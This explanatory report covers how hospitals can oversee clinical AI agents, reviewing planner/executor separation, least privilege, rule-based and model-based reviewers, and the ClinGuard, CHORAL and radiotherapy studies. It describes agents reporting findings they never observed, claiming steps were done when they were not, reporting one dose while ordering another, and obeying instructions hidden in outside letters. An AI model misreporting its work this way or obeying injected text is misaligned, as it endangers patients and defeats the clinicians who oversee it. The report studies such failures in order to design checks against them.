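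An article in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 argued for letting AI's authority grow. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes the article, whose authors include ethics and policy researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, the head of Curai Health and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. They expect AI alone to do better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. They also expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it lose skills. Some of the authors could profit if hospitals agreed, but the argument still deserves an answer.

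Clinician sign-off can do harm. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 doses and 20 are wrong. A clinician corrects 10 of the 20 but also changes 30 correct doses to wrong ones, so patients receive 40 wrong doses instead of 20. Sign-off reduces errors only when clinicians correct more wrong proposals than they make wrong, and whether they do can change as agents improve.

The main weakness of this argument is the limited evidence so far. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that high accuracy on past records does not show that a system is useful in diagnosis. They call for tests at other hospitals, studies that follow new patients, and monitoring after launch. MIRA's lead over four physicians, for instance, came from a simulation with eight conditions.

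Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. By the rule of thumb above, showing that an agent makes a fatal error less than once in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000 cases without a fatal error. Developers now release new models every few months, and each needs a new baseline, so an agent may be replaced before there is enough evidence to give it the authority its designers want.

For most of the tasks in the table, though, this is an argument for waiting. Hospitals can measure the outcomes of renewals and scans. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) notes that some US states, including Utah, already allow AI-supported prescribing under defined human oversight in trial programmes ("sandboxes"). Even anticoagulant doses might eventually qualify, within narrow limits, if a large enough trial showed fewer bleeds and strokes.

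Whether it is right to withdraw treatment depends on what the patient would want and what they would consider a life worth living, so an agent can't build up a record by having its decisions checked against known correct answers. An agent might predict a patient's wishes accurately, but that wouldn't give it the right to act on the prediction. A permanent limit on what agents may do is justified only for decisions of this kind.

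A hospital can record why each task is closed to agents. If the reason is missing evidence, the record should state what evidence would change the restriction and when someone will review it. If the task is closed because the decision belongs to the patient, the family or a clinician acting for them, better test results for agents shouldn't reopen it.

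## Separating the planner from the executor

The software has to enforce the limits a hospital sets on what agents may do, because a language model can misread or fail to follow instructions. The planner should therefore only write plans, and a separate executor should carry out the approved steps.

### Writing a plan that others can check

A plan such as "reduce the warfarin slightly and keep an eye on him" is hard to check because it gives neither the new dose nor the date of the next test. A form with typed fields avoids this. Each field accepts only one kind of entry, such as a date, a number with a unit or a choice from a fixed list, and ordinary code can reject any form with a missing or malformed entry.

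The form below covers the dose change in the warfarin case, where the man's INR was 4.6 and his target was 2 to 3. The doses and time limits are invented.

| Field | Entry | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Bring the INR back to between 2 and 3 | Code compares the target with the one in his record |
| Evidence | Links to today's INR result and to the antibiotic prescription from five days ago | Code confirms that both entries exist, are recent and belong to this patient |
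| Expected effect | A lower INR at the repeat test in three days | The test result shows whether the prediction was right |
| Risks | Too large a cut could leave him exposed to clots | A reviewer or clinician looks for missing risks |
| Commands | Change the daily dose from 5 mg to 4 mg | Code checks the drug, the unit and the size of the change |
| Conditions for stopping | A new INR result arrives, someone else changes the dose, or no doctor signs within four hours | Code checks all three just before the executor acts |

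The evidence field should link to the record instead of repeating it. If the planner copies the INR into the form, it may copy it wrongly, and a reviewer who sees only the form can't tell.

A plan needs conditions for stopping because the patient's situation can change between approval and action. When a plan stops, the software must also alert someone, because the man still has an INR of 4.6 that somebody needs to deal with.

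A plan can be bad even if the form is complete. Code can check whether 4 mg is a permitted dose, but not whether it is the right dose for this man.

### Least privilege

This separation is based on the security principle of least privilege. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) defines this as giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires, and removing any extra ones as soon as it finishes the action that needed them.

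In practice, an agent typically has the same access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Models also can't be relied on to limit their own access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of them chose a tool with more privileges in more than 30% of cases, even though a more limited one would have done the job. Software outside the model therefore has to limit access to tools.

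*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to set them. In the warfarin case, they could work like this:

- **Visible tools:** the planner can't see the prescribing tool at all.
- **Use of a tool:** the executor can use the prescribing tool only when the current step is a dose change.
- **Details of the request:** the executor can change only this man's warfarin, and only to the dose that the doctor signed.
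- **Data returned:** the planner receives his INR results and medication list, but not his psychiatric notes.
- **Delegation:** if the planner asks another agent to look up drug interactions, that agent gets access to the drug database and nothing else.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends combining permanent limits on the executor with limits that last for one step. For example, the executor's role might permanently bar it from discharging patients, while a doctor's signature lets it change one prescription once. Tying actions to roles also makes them easier to audit.

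Separation also helps against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that agents become a security concern when they handle untrusted text and can also use powerful tools. A clinical planner has to read letters from outside the hospital. If one contains a hidden instruction to prescribe an opioid, the planner can at most put the prescription on a form. The executor should receive only the approved fields, so it never reads the letter.

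Checking each agent's permissions separately can miss risks that arise when the permissions combine. Suppose one agent can read HIV results and send summaries to a second agent, which can write to outside clinics. Together they could leak a result that neither could leak alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* therefore proposes analysing the whole set of permissions at the design stage.

Limits can also be too tight. An executor that can order a scan but not cancel one would leave a mistaken order in place until a human noticed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. Someone also has to write the rules, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* says existing work on enforcing rules doesn't solve that problem.

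### The UT Southwestern radiotherapy system

*Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* (Maniscalco, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts much of this into practice. The system, built at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, plans radiotherapy, which treats cancer with carefully aimed radiation.

Radiotherapy planning starts with a CT scan. A radiation oncologist outlines the area to treat and the healthy organs nearby, then sets the prescribed dose and a limit for each organ. A human specialist enters objectives into the planning software, such as a maximum dose for the spinal cord, and gives each one a priority. The software searches for machine settings that best meet the objectives, which usually takes 5 to 30 minutes. The specialist then examines the result, adjusts the objectives and runs the search again.

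Several rounds are usually needed because the objectives conflict. For example, protecting the bladder may leave part of a prostate tumour with too little radiation. With the oncologist's feedback, the process typically takes three to seven days.

The UT Southwestern system takes over the specialist's adjustments. Its seven agents all use the language model GPT-5.2:

1. **Memory Bootstrap** runs once at the start. It looks up lessons from similar cases, finds the dose limits for this patient and recommends the first objectives.
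2. **DVH Analysis** reads dose-volume histograms, which show how much of each organ receives how much radiation. In the first round these are predictions from a separate neural network, trained on 700 patients. From the second round it also sees the plan's calculated doses, and it reports which limits the plan misses.
3. **Image Analysis** looks at slices of the CT scan. From the second round it also sees the dose laid over them, so it can find areas with too much or too little radiation that the tables don't reveal.
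4. **Planning** combines the two analyses into a list of proposed changes.
5. **Critic** is the reviewer. It can approve the changes, approve them with warnings or return them to the Planning agent.
6. **Tool Execution** is the executor. It compares each command with the reason given for it, then sends it to the treatment planning software, which calculates a new dose.
7. **Memory Consolidation** runs once at the end and stores lessons for later cases. The researchers used it on 20 practice cases and switched it off for the main test.

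The agents from DVH Analysis to Tool Execution act once in every round, or more often if the critic sends a proposal back.

The Planning agent fills in a form with three fields: the expected effect of each change, warnings about possible trade-offs, and the commands, with a reason for each. The commands come last so that the model sets out its reasoning before proposing an action. The form has no conditions for stopping. Every case ran for five rounds, although 53.3% had reached their best score by the second. The researchers suggest that a clinical version could stop as soon as a plan is acceptable.

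The system gives each agent fixed permissions at the start of a session:

| Agent | Tools | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Bootstrap | Plan data and stored lessons | Read only |
| DVH Analysis | None | None |
| Image Analysis | None | None |
| Planning | None | None |
| Critic | None | None |
| Tool Execution | Commands to the treatment planning software | Send only |
| Memory Consolidation | Stored lessons | Read and write |

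Four of the seven agents have no tools and work only with the information they are given. Only the executor can send commands to the planning software, so a mistake by the Planning agent affects the plan only if neither the critic nor the executor stops it.

The design still has two weak points. The first is that the executor is a language model, and Maniscalco and colleagues don't describe any ordinary code that checks the commands it sends against those the critic approved. A hospital could easily add this check because the approved commands are already structured. The second is the Memory Consolidation agent, which can't change a plan directly but could store a wrong lesson that influences many later plans.

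### Why fixed code decides who acts next

The orchestrator in this system is ordinary code that calls the agents in a set order. The researchers chose code over a language model to keep the process consistent from case to case.

Fixed code also makes the system safer. A model that chose the next agent might skip the critic, just as the orchestrator in the headache system sometimes failed to call a needed specialist. With fixed code, a proposal can't reach the executor until the critic has run. But the system is less flexible, since it runs the same five agents in every round even when one of them produces nothing new.

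Other radiotherapy systems divide the work differently. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2025), one agent both reads from the planning software and changes its settings. The review *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy* describes GPT-Plan, in which one agent proposes settings, another operates the software and a third evaluates the dose. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System* (2026) describes a proton therapy system that takes physicians' requests in ordinary language and waits for confirmation before it generates a new plan. The tests of these systems used different patients and prescriptions, so we can't tell from them which division of work prevents the most errors.

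### Results on 60 past cases

Maniscalco and colleagues tested their system on 60 patients the hospital had already treated, 20 each with radiotherapy to the brain, lung and prostate. The agents worked without human help and couldn't see the original clinical plan, but the system copied the beam arrangement from that plan, so a human had already made part of the decision.

Half the cases used IMRT (intensity-modulated radiotherapy), here delivered from several fixed angles. The other half used VMAT (volumetric modulated arc therapy), in which the machine delivers radiation while moving in an arc around the patient. Each plan's score is the percentage of written dose criteria it met.

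| Technique | Cases | AI plans | Clinical plans | AI better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMRT | 30 | 94.1% | 84.3% | 25 / 5 / 0 |
| VMAT | 30 | 85.6% | 86.1% | 10 / 8 / 12 |
| Both | 60 | 89.8% | 85.2% | 35 / 13 / 12 |

The AI plans did clearly better with IMRT, while the small difference with VMAT was not statistically significant. The planning software may be part of the reason, because for VMAT it sets the shape of the beam in stages, and the early stages limit what the later ones can change. The agents could adjust the objectives only before the first stage.

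The 89.8% figure uses the best of the five rounds for each patient. The average after the fifth round was 86.0%, only 0.8 points above the clinical plans. Most of the AI's overall lead came from choosing plans by the same score that the researchers used to judge them. A hospital could still fairly let software choose the best round, since the score doesn't depend on knowing the clinical plan.

The system took an average of 101 minutes to run five rounds, which cost about $2.16 in model use. The hospital's usual planning took a median of 53.4 hours, but that was elapsed time, so it probably includes nights and other periods when nobody was working on the plan.

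#### What the critic contributed

The paper doesn't report how often the critic rejected a proposal, and the researchers didn't test the system without the critic. They counted 2,859 changes to the objectives from the second round to the fifth, but only those that went through, so the critic may have stopped many dangerous proposals or none.

Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by testing the radiotherapy system on the same 60 cases without the critic and having specialists look for unsafe commands. The dose score alone might not reflect the critic's value, because a later round can repair a bad change before anyone scores the plan. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a similar experiment with a diagnostic agent, comparing two versions that differed only in the addition of a critic.

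#### What a dose score can't show

No patient was treated with these AI plans, so the test can't show whether they would have controlled more tumours, caused fewer side effects or helped patients live longer.

The score also gives every criterion equal weight and counts each one only as met or missed. For a patient with 20 criteria, a plan that greatly exceeds the spinal cord limit and misses one other criterion would score 90%, while a plan that narrowly misses three minor criteria would score 85%. In this study, spinal cord doses were similar in the AI and clinical plans, but the headline score wouldn't have revealed a problem if there had been one.

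Oncologists also have aims they don't write down. An oncologist might accept a higher dose to one organ because an earlier treatment has already damaged another, and tell the specialist so in conversation. The agents saw only the written goals and received their achievement score after each round. The human specialists may have given up points to meet a request the score didn't include. Maniscalco and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report no ratings of the plans by oncologists. They also describe the cases as relatively standard, so the results may not apply to patients who need repeat radiotherapy or treatment at several sites.

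### Planning during a live conversation

Radiotherapy planning leaves time for checks because no patient is waiting for the next command, but in a conversation a long pause is a problem. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) explain in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* that a single agent can't yet reason deeply and answer at a natural speed. Google therefore gave the two jobs to different agents in two research systems for video consultations, AI co-clinician and AMIE (Video).

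*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes AI co-clinician, in which an agent called the Talker speaks with the patient. A second agent, the Clinical Planner, tracks symptoms, possible diagnoses and unfinished tasks, and guides the Talker. In one simulated consultation, the patient reported double vision, a possible sign of the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The Planner told the Talker to look at the patient's eyes on camera, then kept an eye-movement test on the list of goals for several turns so that the Talker completed each step.

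The Talker is in effect the executor, and its actions are the questions, instructions and advice that the patient hears. The Clinical Planner maintains a list of goals for the Talker to follow. Unlike the radiotherapy planner, it doesn't submit each action for approval.

#### Faster replies, fewer checks

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the later system, AMIE (Video), which adds a Perception agent that monitors video and audio for signs such as a wince or a cough. Its agents work at the same time, while those in the earlier design worked in sequence. In simulated consultations, the average delay before a reply was 2.6 seconds, compared with 21.4 seconds for the earlier design.

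The Talker replies this quickly because it uses the Planner's most recent notes without waiting for new ones. The Planner does its deeper reasoning at most once every 10 seconds of dialogue, so the Talker may answer before the Planner has considered what the patient just said.

Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and mentions for the first time that she is on warfarin. Taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. The Talker has access to the whole conversation and may notice the danger, but no other agent checks its answer before she hears it. If the answer is wrong, the Planner might catch the mistake a few seconds later, and the Talker can then correct it unless she has ended the call.

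Nagda and colleagues reduce the risk by having the Planner work on broad goals that change slowly and by telling the Talker how to handle out-of-date notes, but neither measure can block a dangerous sentence. *AI co-clinician*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the earlier system, says that the Planner verifies that the Talker stays within safe clinical boundaries (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026). The technical paper describes the Planner as correcting the Talker's course, which is a weaker safeguard than approving each reply in advance.

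#### Results with patient actors

The Planner made a large difference even without advance approval. In a study of 120 simulated consultations, Shah and colleagues had resident doctors play the patients and score each consultation against a checklist for the case. AI co-clinician scored 68.8% with the Planner and 25.2% without it, while primary care physicians scored 85.3%. On questions about red flags, AI co-clinician scored 66.7% with the Planner and 18.3% without it, and the physicians scored 86.7%.

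The system still made dangerous mistakes. It didn't screen properly for self-harm in a case of depression. It also sometimes reported examination findings it had never observed, apparently because they fitted the expected diagnosis. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion" and recommend that agents label findings as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. The evidence field of a plan could use the same labels.

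AMIE (Video) did better against physicians. Across 100 scenarios with professional actors, it scored 83% on the case checklists, compared with 68% for primary care physicians. Its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians. In separate simulated consultations, the full system scored 87% and the Talker alone 71%, but the scorer was Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two models AMIE (Video) runs on. The two Google studies used different cases and scorers, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

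A check before the next step might have caught some of AMIE's errors. In one consultation, the patient moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE didn't detect the mistake. It also can't interrupt a patient who is doing an examination incorrectly, because it waits for its turn to speak. Nagda and colleagues say the system isn't ready for real patients.

A live system could apply different checks to different kinds of speech. The Talker could ask questions immediately but hold back advice about drugs until the Planner had caught up and a reviewer had checked the advice. Another Google system, g-AMIE, goes further and leaves individual medical advice to a clinician. A system should never delay advice to call an ambulance, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a late call.

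## Building a reviewer that can stop an action

A reviewer can stop an action only if it sits between the planner and the executor, and the executor cannot act without the reviewer's approval. Google's Clinical Planner could not stop an action because the Talker didn't wait for it.

Hospitals can build the reviewer from deterministic checks, a second language model, or tiers of agents that pass hard cases to the next tier. Each type catches errors that the others can miss.

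### What each kind of reviewer can catch

Suppose the planner in the warfarin case proposes 40 mg instead of 4 mg. A deterministic check with a maximum dose rejects this every time, and anyone can read the rule to find out why. Now suppose the dose is within the limit, but a nurse wrote yesterday that the man had almost stopped eating, which can strengthen warfarin's effect. The check will approve the dose unless someone has written a rule about appetite.

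A second language model can read the nurse's note and object, but it can also overlook the note or repeat the planner's mistake. Liu and colleagues' filter, for example, missed about a fifth of the invented statements and results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists several recurring faults in models that judge other models' work, including leniency, ranking errors in the wrong order of severity, and rejecting a correct answer because the wording differs. The paper offers a partial remedy for leniency, without measuring its effect, and no fixed-rule remedy for the other two.

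Safety may be one of the harder things for a model to judge. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) cites research in which doctors and model judges agreed less about clinical reasoning and safety than about the qualities of a text. It also notes that a wrong action in the patient's record may not show up in the agent's final message. The planner might report reducing a dose to 4 mg but send the ordering system a request for 40 mg, so the reviewer has to check the request itself.

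Arranging agents in tiers reserves the more specialised reviewers for the cases that need them. The weak point is the first tier, because the cases it clears never reach the later tiers. If it wrongly clears 30 of 100 dangerous cases, the later tiers can catch at most 70, however good they are.

Much of the research on model reviewers has them score finished work, where a wrong score harms nobody directly. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that once a model judge is part of live care, its errors can lead to unsafe treatment. It calls for studies of how the judge affects clinicians and patients in the setting where it will be used.

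### ClinGuard's five gates

*ClinGuard*, which a Duke University team released in October 2026, relies mainly on fixed rules. The planner drafts referrals, messages and orders but has no permission to carry them out. The reviewer, or sentinel, puts each proposal through five gates in order:

1. **Scope and privacy:** the agent has permission to do this task and use this patient's data.
2. **Evidence:** every claim links to a source.
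3. **Policy:** the prerequisites are in place, and no rule prohibits the step.
4. **Completeness:** the proposal contains everything the executor needs, and its parts are consistent.
5. **Risk and owner:** the task has a risk tier, a named human owner and a list of the sign-offs it needs.

The sequence stops at the first failure. The possible verdicts are approve, revise (return to the planner with an instruction), veto and escalate. A prohibited step gets both a veto and an escalation.

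In the team's worked example, a patient is ready to move from hospital to a nursing facility. Some patients need a Preadmission Screening and Resident Review (PASRR) form before this move. The planner proposes sending the referral without the form, so the proposal fails at the policy gate. The sentinel returns it with an instruction to attach the form, and the system drafts a task for staff to complete it.

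The sentinel checks each proposal against a frozen copy of the patient's information and a numbered version of the rules, so an investigator who reruns a proposal later gets the same verdict. People write and update the rules, and the sentinel doesn't learn from the planner's proposals, so it can't become more lenient as it processes them.

#### Turning a clinical judgement into a rule

Some rules depend on clinical concepts that have no single measurement. One is haemodynamic instability, meaning that a patient's circulation may be failing. ClinGuard's sample rule counts a patient as unstable if any of these is true:

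- mean arterial pressure has been below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes
- the patient is receiving a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure
- the latest blood lactate is at least 4 mmol/L.

If the record has neither pressure readings nor vasopressor data, the answer is "unknown" and the case goes to the senior doctor. An unknown answer can never lead to approval. If only written notes are available, a small language model or a keyword search can suggest an answer, but the sentinel treats a low-confidence answer as unknown.

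The rule is easy to audit, but it applies a fixed cutoff to a gradual change. A patient whose pressure stays at 66 for an hour counts as stable if the other two conditions are absent, though a doctor at the bedside might disagree.

Before a new rule can block anything, it has to pass three sets of test cases: cases it must catch, legitimate cases it must let through, and cases where it must return "unknown". The hospital also runs the changed rules on past proposals. Someone reviews any proposal that the change would newly block, and a named person must approve any that it would newly allow.

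#### When the reviewer itself fails

ClinGuard "fails closed", which means that it authorises nothing if it can't confirm the version of the rules or write to its audit record. This prevents unchecked actions, but an outage then stops all the agent's work, including urgent referrals. Staff need a way to send those by hand.

Unexpected events also go to a person. If a patient leaves against medical advice or a nursing facility withdraws its offer, the planner can't improvise a new plan. Poorly written rules can therefore send staff too many escalations.

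A reviewer can check actions without adding much delay. In the busiest part of the laboratory test, the sentinel's check took a median of 13 milliseconds, while the planner's model took about 27 seconds to write a proposal.

### ClinGuard's injected-fault test

To test the gates, the Duke team took 200 proposals for synthetic patients and 100 based on real hospital records. They made five copies of each proposal, with one deliberate fault per copy. A fault counted as caught only if the right check fired on the faulty copy and didn't fire on the original.

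| Fault | What the team changed | Caught, synthetic | Caught, hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Removed required content, such as the statement about screening | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| Invented policy | Cited a policy and a guideline that don't exist | 99.0% | 100% |
| Prohibited step | Moved the case past a checkpoint it hadn't met | 100% | 100% |
| Out-of-date information | Used an old copy of the patient's information | 100% | 100% |
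| False completion | Removed some steps but reported the whole job as done | 100% | 100% |
| **All faults** | | **91.1% of 1,000** | **87.4% of 500** |

The figures for missing prerequisites are low partly because neither set of records contained the required screening form. The check therefore already flagged the original records, and the comparison often did not count the added fault as detected. Even so, in 95% of the synthetic cases, removing the content changed the verdict from a request for revision to a block.

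The checks detected almost all of the other four faults, but these faults never made the verdict stricter in this way. The executor still couldn't act, but the planner could try again. A hospital might want a person to know that its planner had cited an invented policy, even if the next draft had no faults.

The test also caught two errors that nobody had planted. The check for invented policies flagged two of the 200 unaltered synthetic proposals, and the team confirmed that the planner had written malformed identifiers in both.

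#### Why no case reached approval

The 674 cases that failed to reach approval came from a separate test of speed under load. They averaged 2.9 violations each, many of which the planner could fix by rewriting. It could not supply screening forms, insurance records or contact details that were missing from the data, so refusing those cases was correct under the rules.

The result doesn't show how often the sentinel would wrongly stop a sound proposal. Encouragingly, most of the individual checks rarely fired on the unaltered synthetic proposals, but a proposal has to pass all of them, so the overall rate of wrongful stops could still be higher. The cases also listed no required sign-offs, so they didn't test the sign-off check.

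The ClinGuard paper criticises an earlier system of sentinel agents for a similar gap in testing. The earlier system intercepted all 162 staged attacks, but its developers didn't test it on harmless messages, so a program that blocked everything would have done equally well. A better test of ClinGuard would use complete records, include many sound proposals, and count both the faults it missed and the sound proposals it stopped.

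#### Why invented faults say little about natural ones

The Duke team based the five faults on the gates themselves, so every fault had a check designed to find it. The test shows that the checks work as intended, but not how many real errors they don't cover.

For example, a referral could have every required form and link but describe a patient as able to walk alone, based on an assessment made before she fell yesterday. The referral would still pass if no rule compared mobility assessments with later notes about falls.

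Suppose the five fault types make up 60% of a hospital's real errors, and the sentinel misses all the others. If it caught 91.1% of those five types, it would catch about 55% of all errors. Nobody yet knows the true share. The team plans to collect natural faults while the system runs in shadow mode, and suggests hospital incident reports as another source.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight: a ladder of agents

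*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges reviewers in three tiers, modelled on the way nurses, doctors and specialists pass cases to one another. One agent reads the case and chooses the kinds of expertise it needs. Another assigns experts to the tiers, with up to three in the first, two in the second and one in the third. The experts are language models prompted to act as, for example, a nurse, a cardiologist or an ethicist.

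Each agent returns four things:

- a risk level: low, medium, high or critical
- its confidence, from 0 to 1
- its reasoning, in words
- an escalation flag, which is either yes or no.

A tier refers a case to the next tier if any of its agents flags the case or the group decides to escalate. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with comments. Once the case stops moving between tiers, a final agent reads all the opinions and writes the assessment.

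The formal rule uses only the flags and the next tier's answer. An agent could rate a case as critical but leave its flag at "no", and the case would not be escalated if the other agents also left their flags at "no". Ordinary code could prevent this by escalating every case rated high or critical. A hospital might also remove the next tier's ability to refuse such cases.

Low confidence alone would be a poor trigger for asking a human to help. The agents often asked for human help when their confidence was above 0.9, mainly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. An agent can be highly confident that a case is dangerous, which is a good reason to involve a doctor.

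#### Benchmark results

The researchers compared the ladder with ten other methods, including single models, voting and debate. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on four of the five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Ladder | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical red teaming | Appropriate answers to prompts designed to expose failures | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| SafetyBench | Correct answers about physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
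| Medical triage | Choices that match a stated ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to harmful requests paired with images | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The paper's main claim is that the ladder leads on four of the five benchmarks, with gains of up to 8.2%. However, its leads on SafetyBench and MM-SafetyBench are smaller than the reported variation in the scores. On the fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, the ladder scored 4.85 and the next method 4.81. This result is hard to interpret because the paper describes lower scores as safer but ranks higher ones as better.

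All five benchmarks score answers to questions or prompts. None tests whether the ladder can stop a wrong order in a patient's record.

#### Removing the first tier

Kim, Jeong and colleagues also removed agents tier by tier and measured safety on MedSafetyBench. Removing all three first-tier agents lowered the score most, and removing the single third-tier agent lowered it least. This fits the idea that the first tier matters most, but the larger drop could also come from removing three agents instead of one. A fairer test would remove the same number of agents from each tier.

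A second experiment supports the same idea without that problem. The researchers kept all the tiers but changed which models worked in each. Putting the strongest model in the first tier and the weakest in the last was almost as safe as using the strongest model everywhere. The reverse order was less safe. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore use cheaper models in the later tiers, although the usual instinct is to start with a cheap screening model.

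#### The clinician study

Six doctors each worked through 20 triage scenarios. They made their own decision first, then saw the agents' opinions, the path the case had taken and the final recommendation. When the system used the doctors' feedback, its accuracy rose from 40% to 60%, or from eight correct answers to 12 if each scenario counts once.

The gain came from the doctors, so it supports passing cases to people but is little evidence of how well the agents review one another. Even with the doctors' help, the system got two in five answers wrong. The sample is also too small to estimate the benefit precisely.

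The doctors agreed moderately about whether each case had needed human oversight (a reliability score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less about whether the final recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all about whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10). If doctors can't agree on whether an answer is safe, it is hard to measure how often a reviewer agent is right.

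### CHORAL: specialists check the summary

In a ladder of agents, the lower ones pass their findings to the higher ones, and the last agent can introduce an error when it combines them. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of review by having specialist agents check what the orchestrator has written about their findings.

The system uses data from phones and short questionnaires to help psychiatrists prepare for follow-up visits. Four specialist agents each cover one area (depression, anxiety, stress or sleep) and predict whether it will be at a high level about two weeks later. An orchestrator combines their findings into one assessment and lists the claims it makes about each area. Each specialist then marks the claims in its own area as confirmed, partial or ruled out, citing evidence, and reports anything important the orchestrator left out. The orchestrator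 revises the assessment, and the process can run for up to three rounds.

This design suits the summary a clinician reads before signing. Suppose one agent in the warfarin case finds a second interacting drug, but the orchestrator omits it from the doctor's screen. The agent that found the drug can detect the omission, but a reviewer that receives only the summary can't.

Koh and colleagues tested CHORAL on past data from 74 college students. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on high and low states, was 0.673, compared with 0.639 for a single agent and 0.672 for always predicting no change. Predicting no change can never warn of a decline, but CHORAL detected 118 of the 295 changes from low to high, and the single agent detected 104.

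The researchers also tried the system without the orchestrator, which removed the summary, the specialists' review and the revisions. This version detected 137 of the 295 declines, 19 more than the full system, but it also raised about 424 false alerts, compared with about 295 for the full system. Which version is better depends on what staff do with an alert and how much harm a missed decline causes. Because the three steps were removed together, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the review itself.

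CHORAL made an average of 16.1 model calls per case and used 392,000 tokens, while the single agent made 3.6 calls and used 77,000.

Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians compared CHORAL with the single agent. They rated CHORAL 5.41 out of 7 for helping them spot alternative interpretations, and the single agent 4.25. They also rated CHORAL higher for showing them where they could challenge its judgement. One clinician said that just knowing several agents had checked the answer made the system more comfortable to use. That comfort may be misplaced, because all the agents ran on the same model, and the researchers warn against treating the agents' agreement as independent confirmation.

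### Combining fixed rules with a model

Rules should come first because they take little compute and are predictable. A model can then check for problems the rules don't cover. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment with this arrangement. One version has only access permissions, another adds 11 deterministic rules, and a third adds a language model that checks every action that passed the rules. The planner's model, instructions and tools stay the same, so the comparison can isolate what each layer adds.

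The rules check, for example, that a cited report exists, belongs to the right patient and examination, and is the current version. The model can assess whether the report supports what the agent wrote about it, which the rules can't do. The model receives all the sources available to the agent, including those the agent didn't cite, because a reviewer that reads only the cited evidence will miss a contradiction elsewhere in the record.

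The two layers need a fixed order of authority. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a rejection by a rule overrides a model's approval, and a model can never overturn a rule. Otherwise the reviewer could approve a dose above the limit because the planner's explanation was persuasive. A rule will sometimes be wrong for a particular patient, so a clinician needs a way to override it and record the reason.

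A hospital could combine the verdicts like this:

| Result of the rules | Result of the model's check | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable fault | Not run | The planner gets the proposal back with a reason |
| Prohibited action | Not run | The system blocks it and alerts a person |
| Unknown | Not run | A person decides |
| Pass | Objection | The planner can correct it, then a person decides if the objection remains |
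| Pass | No answer, or unsure | A person decides |
| Pass | No objection | The action goes ahead, or to a clinician if it needs sign-off |

The number of corrections needs a limit, because a planner with unlimited attempts may eventually produce wording that the reviewer model accepts. The radiology system allows two corrections after a rejection.

Adding a model to the rules can't let more wrong orders through if the model can't override the rules, but it can delay correct orders. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed orders are wrong, and 30 of these break a written rule. The rules stop those 30. If the model catches 12 of the remaining 20, eight wrong orders get through. But if it also flags 2% of the 950 correct orders, it delays 19 of them, more than the 12 wrong orders it caught.

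A model reviewer could be worthwhile for anticoagulant doses, where one missed error might cause a fatal bleed, but not for routine paperwork. A hospital can use the checkability scores from the risk assessment to help decide where to test one. A model would add little to the renewal of a stable prescription, which fixed rules can check fully, but it could catch errors in a scan order or a warfarin dose, which rules can check only in part.

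A hospital can turn some of the model's objections into rules. If clinicians keep agreeing with its objections about warfarin patients who have stopped eating, the hospital can add a field for food intake to the nursing form and write a check that reads it. The new rule needs its own test cases, including patients fasting for a planned operation.

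## Finding errors that agreement among agents hides

A reviewer's approval is good evidence for a plan only if the reviewer would have objected to a bad one. Agents built on the same language model may share its mistakes, and an agent may accept a conclusion because others already have. False consensus is agreement that comes from shared errors or deference rather than from separate checks of the evidence.

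### What a second approval is worth

Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans and 100 of them (10%) are wrong. If the reviewer misses 20% of wrong plans, 20 get through, or 2% of all plans.

Now suppose that half of the wrong plans come from a blind spot that the planner and reviewer share. For example, neither may know that a new drug strengthens warfarin's effect. The reviewer approves all 50 of these plans and misses 20% of the other 50, so 60 wrong plans get through, or 6% of all plans.

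Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot barely helps. It catches eight of the 10 wrong plans that the first reviewer missed outside the blind spot, but none of the 50 inside it, so 52 wrong plans still get through (5.2%). A second reviewer without the blind spot would cut the number to 12, even if it also missed 20% of the wrong plans it saw.

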